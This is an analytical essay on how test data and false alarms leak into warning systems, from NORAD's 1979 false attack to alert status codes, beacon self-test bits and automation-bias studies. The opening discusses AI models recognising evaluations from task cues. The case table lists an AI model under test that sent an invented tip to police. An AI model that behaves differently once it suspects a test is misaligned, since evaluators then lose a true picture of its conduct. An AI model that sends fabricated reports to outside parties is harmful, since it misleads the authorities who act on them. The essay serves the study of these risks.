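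Some clues remain even in a flawless simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes clues in the simulated surroundings from clues in the task itself. Better engineering can remove the first kind, but the second is harder to avoid, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), because many dangerous behaviours can arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in ordinary use. A model could reasonably suspect a test from such a task alone.

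The suspicion that an alarming input is a test comes from how rarely such inputs are real, and acting on it is risky. Missile warning is an extreme example, because every mass attack that has appeared on NORAD's displays has been a drill, a test or a fault. A program trained only on this record would have good statistical grounds to reject the next apparent attack too. Its rejections would be correct until a real attack occurred, and it would reject that attack as well.

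### Where the system ends

Whether a fault can be detected from inside a system depends on what the system includes. In November 1979, NORAD's computers could not have identified a perfect simulation, but the wider warning system exposed the false attack because it included direct lines from the sensors. These lines gave officers more data by another route rather than a better analysis of NORAD's data.

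Warning systems do not always receive the information they need to recognise a false alarm. The record Quakebot received contained an impossible date, so a program could have caught the error without consulting anyone. Recognising the fake Democratic login page as a test, however, required information from the people in Michigan who had organised the test.

A test label makes the data's origin part of *x*. Strategic Command's instruction, for example, requires operators to begin voice reports in drills with "exercise, exercise, exercise". A receiver that gets the label and understands it can tell the test from a real event.

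However, when a label nearly always works, a test that loses its label can be more convincing. If 99 in every 100 leaked tests keep their label and real warnings never carry one, an unlabelled warning is 100 times as likely in a real event as in a test. The starting odds of 1 to 100 that a warning is real then become even. At Atlanta's airport in 2006, the screener had good reason to take the X-ray image seriously, because the notice that normally identified a test had not appeared.

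### Detectors that learn from simulations

Machine learning makes the problem harder when the event is rare. A detector is trained on examples, but there may be few recordings of large earthquakes and none of a mass nuclear attack. Developers can fill the gap with simulations. If a similar simulation later leaks into the live system, it may resemble the detector's training data more closely than a real event would.

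Earthquake research already relies on simulated data. *Benchmarking seismic phase associators* (2025) compares programs that work out which wave arrivals at different stations belong to the same earthquake. The deep-learning programs usually train on synthetic data, and their performance depends critically on how large and realistic the training sets are. According to *A computer vision-based approach to clean seismic catalogues* (2025), the main limitation of synthetic training data is that the complexity of real seismograms is hard to reproduce.

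In *Rapid wavefield forecasting for earthquake early warning*, Lyu, Nakata and colleagues (2025) present WaveCastNet, a model that uses the first few seconds of ground motion to forecast how shaking will spread across the San Francisco Bay Area. They trained it entirely on simulations of small earthquakes at 960 points on and near the Hayward Fault. It typically predicted the strength of shaking in similar simulations to within 5 per cent, but did worse on a simulated earthquake across the bay on the San Andreas Fault.

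To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model on resampled data. For the simulated earthquakes, the versions' forecasts of peak shaking had a spread of less than 1 per cent of the average, on a logarithmic scale. The researchers took this as a sign of high reliability, which it probably is for earthquakes like those in the training data. But all 50 versions learned from the same simulator, so if it misrepresents the ground, they can all be wrong in the same way. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that they would forecast a real earthquake accurately.

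WaveCastNet was trained only on simulations but gave promising results on recordings of a real earthquake. Lyu and colleagues still describe the gap between synthetic and real data as an open challenge. In *Universal neural networks for real-time earthquake early warning trained with generalized earthquakes*, Zhang and Zhang (2024) instead recombined data to create artificial earthquakes at any location and with any arrangement of stations, so that one model could work in many regions.

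Detectors in other fields show the same gap. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) reports a marked mismatch when a satellite program trained on simulated images received real ones in orbit. The simulations used coarser pictures from a different satellite. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) found that detectors trained only on synthetic images generalised poorly to real thermal images, but even a small amount of real data improved them substantially.

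These studies show that training on simulated data can leave a detector less accurate on real events. It is plausible that such a detector would also be more confident about a leaked test than about a real event, especially if the same simulator produced both the training data and the test, but the studies do not show this directly. Engineers could check by running a detector on real recordings and on simulations like those used in tests, then comparing its confidence in each.

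The same reasoning casts doubt on the common safeguard of distrusting inputs that look unlike the training data. If the training data are mostly simulations, this check could accept a leaked simulation and flag a real event as suspect, which would make both errors more likely.

Training on real data does not reliably solve the problem either. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (2025) describes a detector trained on real drones. It did almost as well on synthetic drones as on real ones at 5 and 10 metres, though the gap was larger at 15 metres. The researchers then removed the synthetic drones' propellers to test whether the detector relied on them. Accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the detector recognised the shape of the body. A person would know at once that a drone without propellers cannot fly, but a test only has to be realistic in the features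 that the detector uses.

*GURU* compared its simulated satellite manoeuvres with historical ones and had tracking data to check 607 of them. In one case, the simulated orbit stayed within 0.73 kilometres of the observed one. Such accuracy should make a detector trained on the simulations more useful in real operations, but it also leaves less evidence by which anyone could recognise a leaked simulation.

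There is less public evidence on missile warning. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) used simulated flights to develop a model that predicts a missile's path, but the model is research rather than a working warning system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that users may trust a launch-detection algorithm too much and stop looking for its errors, even if it was trained on too little data.

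Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is likely to be modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated system. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he argues that AI could compare sensor readings with data from past missile launches.

Developers have plenty of data on real missile launches, but only exercises and simulations of a mass attack on North America. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the warning satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. A detector that learns from these launches should become good at recognising a rocket, but recognising a mass attack is harder. A replayed recording of a real launch would also match the historical data perfectly.

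Some participants at the federation's roundtable thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sensors could make an accidental error more likely. For example, the model might merge the satellite and radar data into a single score. An officer who saw only that score could not make the comparison that exposed the false attack of November 1979.

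## Which outside checks work, and what they cost

When test data look like a real event, people need information from outside the data to recognise the mistake. The table compares how twelve false alarms were discovered. "Detection" is the time until someone who could correct the alarm knew or strongly suspected that it was false. "Correction" is the time until the people acting on the alarm learned that it was false.

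| Case | Route of the error | What exposed it | Detection | Correction | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcast order, 1971 | Operator ran an emergency tape instead of the test tape | Stations were expecting a test, and some checked | Not known | Over 40 minutes | Separate storage; a practised way to cancel |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test scenario entered the live computers | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Under 1 minute | 6 to 8 minutes | Separate test computer |
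| NORAD, 6 March 1980 | Switch in the wrong position | Advance notice and an open voice line | At once | At once | A barrier that did not depend on one switch |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip altered a line check | Sensors showed no missiles; displays disagreed | 2 to 3 minutes | 32 minutes | Line check without missile numbers |
| Atlanta airport, 2006 | Test notice failed to appear | Hand search, then inquiry | Not known | About 2 hours | A working test label |
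| Los Angeles Times, 2017 | Software reported a 1925 earthquake as new | Impossible date; no shaking | Within 14 minutes | 14 minutes to 1 hour | Rejection of future dates |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Officer took a drill for an attack | Colleagues knew about the drill | 1 to 2 minutes | 38 minutes | Second approval; prepared correction |
| AccuWeather, February 2018 | Software published a tsunami test | The weather service knew it had sent a test | Within 5 minutes | From 5 minutes | Check of the status code |
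| Democratic Party, 2018 | Security firm found a test phishing page | The test's organisers explained it | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 2 days | Notice to the national party |
| Ontario, 2020 | Officer used the live system for a test | The plant's operator denied an incident | Within 1 hour | 108 minutes | Distinct live and test screens |
| Washington airliners, 2025 | Equipment imitated an aircraft | Clear skies and empty radar, then signal analysis | Minutes to days | Days | Notice to air traffic control |
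| Philadelphia police, 2026 | AI model under test sent an invented tip | The developer reviewed its records | Not published | 81 days | Block on form submissions |

The people on duty detected the mistake within minutes when they could see an independent sensor or already knew about the test, but took much longer when only another organisation could explain what had happened. The correction often came long after they detected it, most obviously in Hawaii.

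The table includes only failures, so it cannot show how often each check succeeds. DHS OIG reported that American authorities sent 9,564 test messages to radio and television stations between April 2012 and January 2018, alongside more than 36,000 alerts. Most tests evidently cause no alarm, but nobody kept the records needed to calculate a failure rate.

### Before the data arrive

Isolating test systems from live ones keeps test data from reaching receivers, so no one has to recognise the data as a test. But isolation costs money and leaves the live links untested.

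Advance notice helps in some cases where isolation cannot. The missile command posts used a form of it in 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater explain that officers called routine missile display conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual data, as well as for harmless detections. Officers held 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months, or nearly seven a day. Each one warned the command posts about a possible oddity but also took the duty officers' attention, and frequent harmless calls could make an unusual one easier to overlook.

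Advance notice also has to reach the right people. It did little good in Hawaii, where the supervisor who was told about the drill misunderstood which shift it was for.

### Labels that software can read

A label travels with the message, so it can reach people whom no one thought to notify. The most widely applicable standard is the Common Alerting Protocol, a digital format for all kinds of public warning. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), issued by an industry standards body, requires every message to have one of five status codes:

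| Status | What receivers should do |
|---|---|
| Actual | All targeted recipients may act on it |
| Exercise | Only designated participants in the exercise act on it |
| System | Use it for the alert network's internal functions |
| Test | Disregard it; it is for technical testing only |
| Draft | Do not act on it in its current form |

Keeping status separate from the type of event is a sound design because a sender can describe a tsunami in full detail and still mark the message as an exercise. The test can then be realistic without being ambiguous. The sender should also name the exercise in a note, because only some receivers are supposed to respond to an "Exercise" message and the others should do nothing. This makes "Exercise" harder to automate than "Test".

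However, the code records only what the sender selected. Someone who believes a missile is coming will select "Actual", and so may someone who thinks the software is in training mode. The standard supports digital signatures, but like the code word of 1971, they confirm who sent the alert, not whether the emergency is real. The standard's severity and certainty fields don't help either, because a realistic exercise will copy their values from a real emergency.

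The older codes for American radio and television instead identify tests by a three-letter event code in the header that begins each alert. eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, lists RWT for a required weekly test, RMT for a required monthly test and NPT for a national periodic test alongside codes for real events, such as AVW for an avalanche warning.

A test event code works well for checking that equipment receives and relays a message. It is less suitable for rehearsing a particular emergency, because the single event field cannot hold both "avalanche warning" and "test". If a drill uses the avalanche code, the spoken or written message has to say that it is a drill. Software that translates alerts from the newer format also has to block a message marked "Exercise", or at least keep it identifiable as an exercise, because copying only the event code would remove the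 label.

In 2011, equipment built the on-screen text from a live code, which confused deaf viewers. For a national test sent with the code NPT and a location code covering the whole country, the regulations in the eCFR now prescribe a sentence beginning "This is a nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System". If the sender uses the right code, viewers no longer have to interpret its name.

Labels can also be audible. In monthly tests, the tsunami sirens on Washington's coast play the Westminster chimes, followed by a spoken test message in English and Spanish, according to the Washington Emergency Management Division's *Tsunami Siren*. People too far away to make out the words can still tell the chimes from the emergency wail. Each October, the state uses the wail in an earthquake drill and has to rely on advance publicity to tell people it is a test.

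The siren label failed during one monthly test in Clallam County, when people heard a real evacuation message. Peninsula Daily News' *Human error blamed for tsunami warning glitches* reports that an official had been trying to test the sirens in neighbouring Jefferson County, but Clallam's sounded instead. The state blamed human error and missing restrictions in a new phone app. KIRO 7 reported that the vendor then added restrictions to stop one county from activating another's sirens, but an official could still choose the wrong recording for their own county.

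### A signal that satellites should ignore

Ships, aircraft and hikers carry distress beacons to call for rescue through Cospas-Sarsat, an international satellite system. Owners need to check that a beacon can transmit, but a normal transmission could start a search. Designers therefore gave beacons a self-test mode, which broadcasts a real radio signal with a label that should keep the satellites from processing it.

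The difference is in a short pattern near the start of the message. After 15 ones, which let the receiver lock on to the signal's timing, the beacon sends nine bits known as frame synchronisation. ITU (1990), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, specified them:

| Mode | Frame synchronisation |
|---|---|
| Distress | 000101111 |
| Self-test | 011010000 |

The last eight bits of the self-test pattern are the opposite of those in the distress pattern, so random noise would have to flip all eight to turn a self-test into a distress signal at that position. In NORAD's old line check, one flipped bit was enough to falsely indicate incoming missiles.

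The owner's controls add further protection. According to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Beacon testing policy*, self-test has its own switch position and sends only one burst. NOAA's *Emergency Beacon Testing*, the US guidance, allows owners to run this test without permission, so routine checks stay easy. It requires approval for any test outside self-test mode. These tests are rarer, and the satellites will process them.

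Even this label failed when a receiver changed. *SARP-3 / Beacon Malfunction* (Baker, 2012) explains that the first two generations of satellite processor recognised the self-test pattern and dropped the signal. The third generation ignored that pattern and searched the message's 144 bits only for the nine-bit distress pattern. If it found those nine bits anywhere, it treated the message as a distress call and read the beacon's identity from the next bit onwards, so the resulting identity was missing its beginning.

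The distress pattern is quite likely to appear in the wrong place. Nine random bits have a 1 in 512 chance of matching it, but the rest of a 144-bit message contains 112 overlapping nine-bit stretches. If those bits were random, about one message in five would contain the pattern somewhere. This is only a rough guide because real beacon messages are not random. However, a beacon whose data happened to contain the pattern could cause the same error at every test.

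Some beacons made matters worse by transmitting every ten seconds in self-test mode instead of once, which happened in many of the cases France reported. Baker identified four beacon models with transmission problems and noted that the next satellite, due for launch that September, would not have a fix. A processor is difficult to replace after launch, so the designers of a label need to test every new receiver against that label, including with awkward data inside an otherwise valid test message.

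### People who trust the machine

When isolation and labels fail, a person has to decide whether to believe the alarm. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, can weaken this check. It leads people to miss events that the machine doesn't report and to follow its bad advice even when better evidence is available.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was highly reliable but occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

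Professional experience gives only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
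| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists, who resisted bad advice best, misclassified more than half of the images that came with it. They work with such images every day, whereas no officer has ever seen a real mass nuclear attack.

Adding a second person may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook events that the automation missed and to follow its incorrect instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow incorrect instructions, but it didn't reduce the number of events they overlooked. A second approver is most useful when that person has separate information, as the other officers in Hawaii did.

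People's reliance on AI advice also varies with how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with human or AI advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to an AI warning tool could therefore make its users overconfident in it.

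None of these experiments reproduced a missile command post, so their error rates do not predict how often officers would believe a false warning of an attack. NORAD's officers quickly rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, but they could compare them with direct sensor displays. Without those displays, a person checking a warning would be much less able to find an error.

### A correct warning in the wrong state

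People can also raise a false alarm from accurate information. On the evening of 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and the National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for parts of Alaska. Staff at Washington State's emergency management agency saw the warning and activated the tsunami sirens along the state's coast, although Washington was not under a warning.

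A spokesperson said that the staff had acted "before fully understanding the warning", according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). The agency's procedure was to use the sirens only when Washington itself was under a tsunami warning. That evening, the recorded announcement correctly said that the weather service had issued a tsunami warning, but wrongly told people on the coast that they were at risk.

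Residents drove to higher ground. A council member in the town of Ilwaco heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions, and thought the mistake had put lives at risk. In Grays Harbor County alone, the emergency call centre received more than 900 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Grays Harbor County says tsunami sirens sounded in error after Alaska earthquake* (2026). Another county struggled to find out what was happening because it was looking for information about a threat that did not exist.

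The staff probably had time to check. According to a state analysis cited by OPB, waves from a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island would take more than three hours to reach several towns on Washington's coast. The Aleutians are farther from Washington than Kodiak is. A call to the National Tsunami Warning Center would have taken a few minutes, and a program could have compared the area under warning with the sirens' locations almost instantly.

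The agency had managed this before. After a magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Alaska, its staff stayed in constant contact with the tsunami centre, according to Washington Emergency Management Division's *Tsunami risk highlighted after Alaska 8.2 earthquake*. It has promised to review what went wrong in 2026. Until the agency publishes the results, it is unclear whether the staff misread the area, skipped a step or expected the warning to expand to Washington.

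The case weakens any argument that human approval would fix automated false alarms, because the automated message correctly named the area at risk and people extended the warning to the wrong coast.

### Delay and missed events

The time available for a check ranges from hours for a distant tsunami to seconds for a collision warning or an earthquake alert. When there are only seconds, nearly all the checking has to happen in the equipment or before anyone switches on a test.

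Requiring a second person's approval can also block a real warning. Suppose two officers each wrongly approve 1 in 100 false alerts and wrongly reject 2 in 100 real ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve an alert, the share of false alerts sent falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the share of real ones blocked rises from 2 in 100 to almost 4 in 100. If both officers rely on the same faulty display, the second approval may prevent few additional false alerts but still add delay.

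People who know that a test is under way may also doubt a real event. On 11 September 2001, NORAD was holding an annual exercise, Vigilant Guardian, when air traffic controllers in Boston called its north-eastern air defence sector about a hijacked airliner. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" and the controller said it was real.

Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Nasypany, who was running the sector's operations floor, later recalled thinking that somebody had started the exercise early. The official commission on the attacks described the exercise as a simulated bomber attack from the former Soviet Union, but according to the journalist Michael Bronner, that day's scenarios also included a hijacking, so the real report could reasonably be mistaken for part of the drill.

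General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, told the commission that switching from the exercise to the real event took about 30 seconds. The commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because more staff were on duty. Eberhart had an interest in defending his command, and his estimate cannot account for every moment of doubt each person had. But the commission's conclusion is plausible, and there is no good evidence that the exercise prevented an interception.

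Asking the question was a good check because it took seconds and got a clear answer from someone outside the exercise. It worked because the caller had direct knowledge of the hijacking and both people used the same words to distinguish an exercise from a real event. The check might not be possible if an attack damaged communications.

Hart and Goldwater worried about a harder case, in which a real attack arrives while officers are still looking for the source of false data. The senators pointed out that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many sensors and command posts early in the attack, so the search could use up the minutes when the system was most useful.

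One remedy is to have some staff trace the fault while others keep watching the independent sensors. If staff declare one source false, that judgment applies only to that source.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

After the Washington sirens, the Ilwaco council member feared that residents would not believe the next ones. The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the recent share of false warnings in each area. A share one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The study controlled for other influences but did not observe whether victims had ignored a warning because of earlier false ones.

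Trainor and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring behaviour in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, a survey of people in areas that had received tornado warnings. Residents of counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to report taking protective action. However, residents' own estimates of the false alarm rate bore little relation to the actual rate, which makes it harder to explain the effect as a simple loss of trust.

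A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter. Survey answers may differ from behaviour in a storm, but Trainor's study also relied on what people reported.

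Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide night after night whether to treat a town's roads for ice. Participants followed the advice they were given less often when it had produced more false alarms. A modest reduction in false alarms made little difference, but telling participants the probability of freezing improved their trust and their decisions. The stakes were points in a game, and people may be more willing to risk points than their lives.

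These studies suggest that repeated false alarms can reduce compliance, though not always and probably not by much in any one case. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a single test message sent to the public by mistake. People may forgive a forecast that does not come true because it still reflected a real storm, whereas a missile alert sent during a drill suggests that the organisation cannot control its own equipment. This distinction fits DeYoung's finding that Hawaii residents expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than missile warnings.

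A fast, candid correction should limit the damage. The Common Alerting Protocol provides for this with a cancellation that refers to the specific message it withdraws. Telephone systems stop delivering the original, and broadcasters announce the cancellation. OASIS also lists as a benefit of the standard that one message can activate television, telephones and sirens together, so that people receive "corroboration of the alert through multiple channels" and are more likely to act. During a false alarm this can be a problem, because all of those channels repeat one source, as the sirens at Pearl Harbor did in 2018.

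### What "human control" covers

Governments have committed to human control mainly over nuclear weapons, where an error would be worst. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use these weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

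A month later, the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that humans take positive action to carry out a president's decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control and oversight. The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it, so it puts little pressure on them.

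These commitments differ in how much they cover. Biden and Xi's statement covered only the decision to use a weapon. Under it, an AI system could still classify sensor data, suppress a supposed false alarm or recommend an attack option, as long as a person made the final choice. The 2022 American wording is broader because it also covers actions that inform the decision, which surely include missile warning.

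But "in the loop" does not specify what the person must be able to see. It covers both an officer who approves a single AI-generated threat score and one who can compare the satellite data with the radar data. The commitments also don't set a minimum time for judgement, require evidence from outside the AI system, or specify who may overrule the system.

In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who respond to it, because both tasks would be extremely stressful and involve different considerations. They admitted that the idea had received little formal study. An AI system that both assessed an attack and proposed a response would combine the two tasks, even if a human approved the result.

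The narrower commitments also do not cover the steps that come before a decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 1980, false data led bomber crews to start their engines and a command aircraft to take off, although nobody had decided to use a weapon. A rule that requires human control over only the final decision would allow a machine to order both of those steps.
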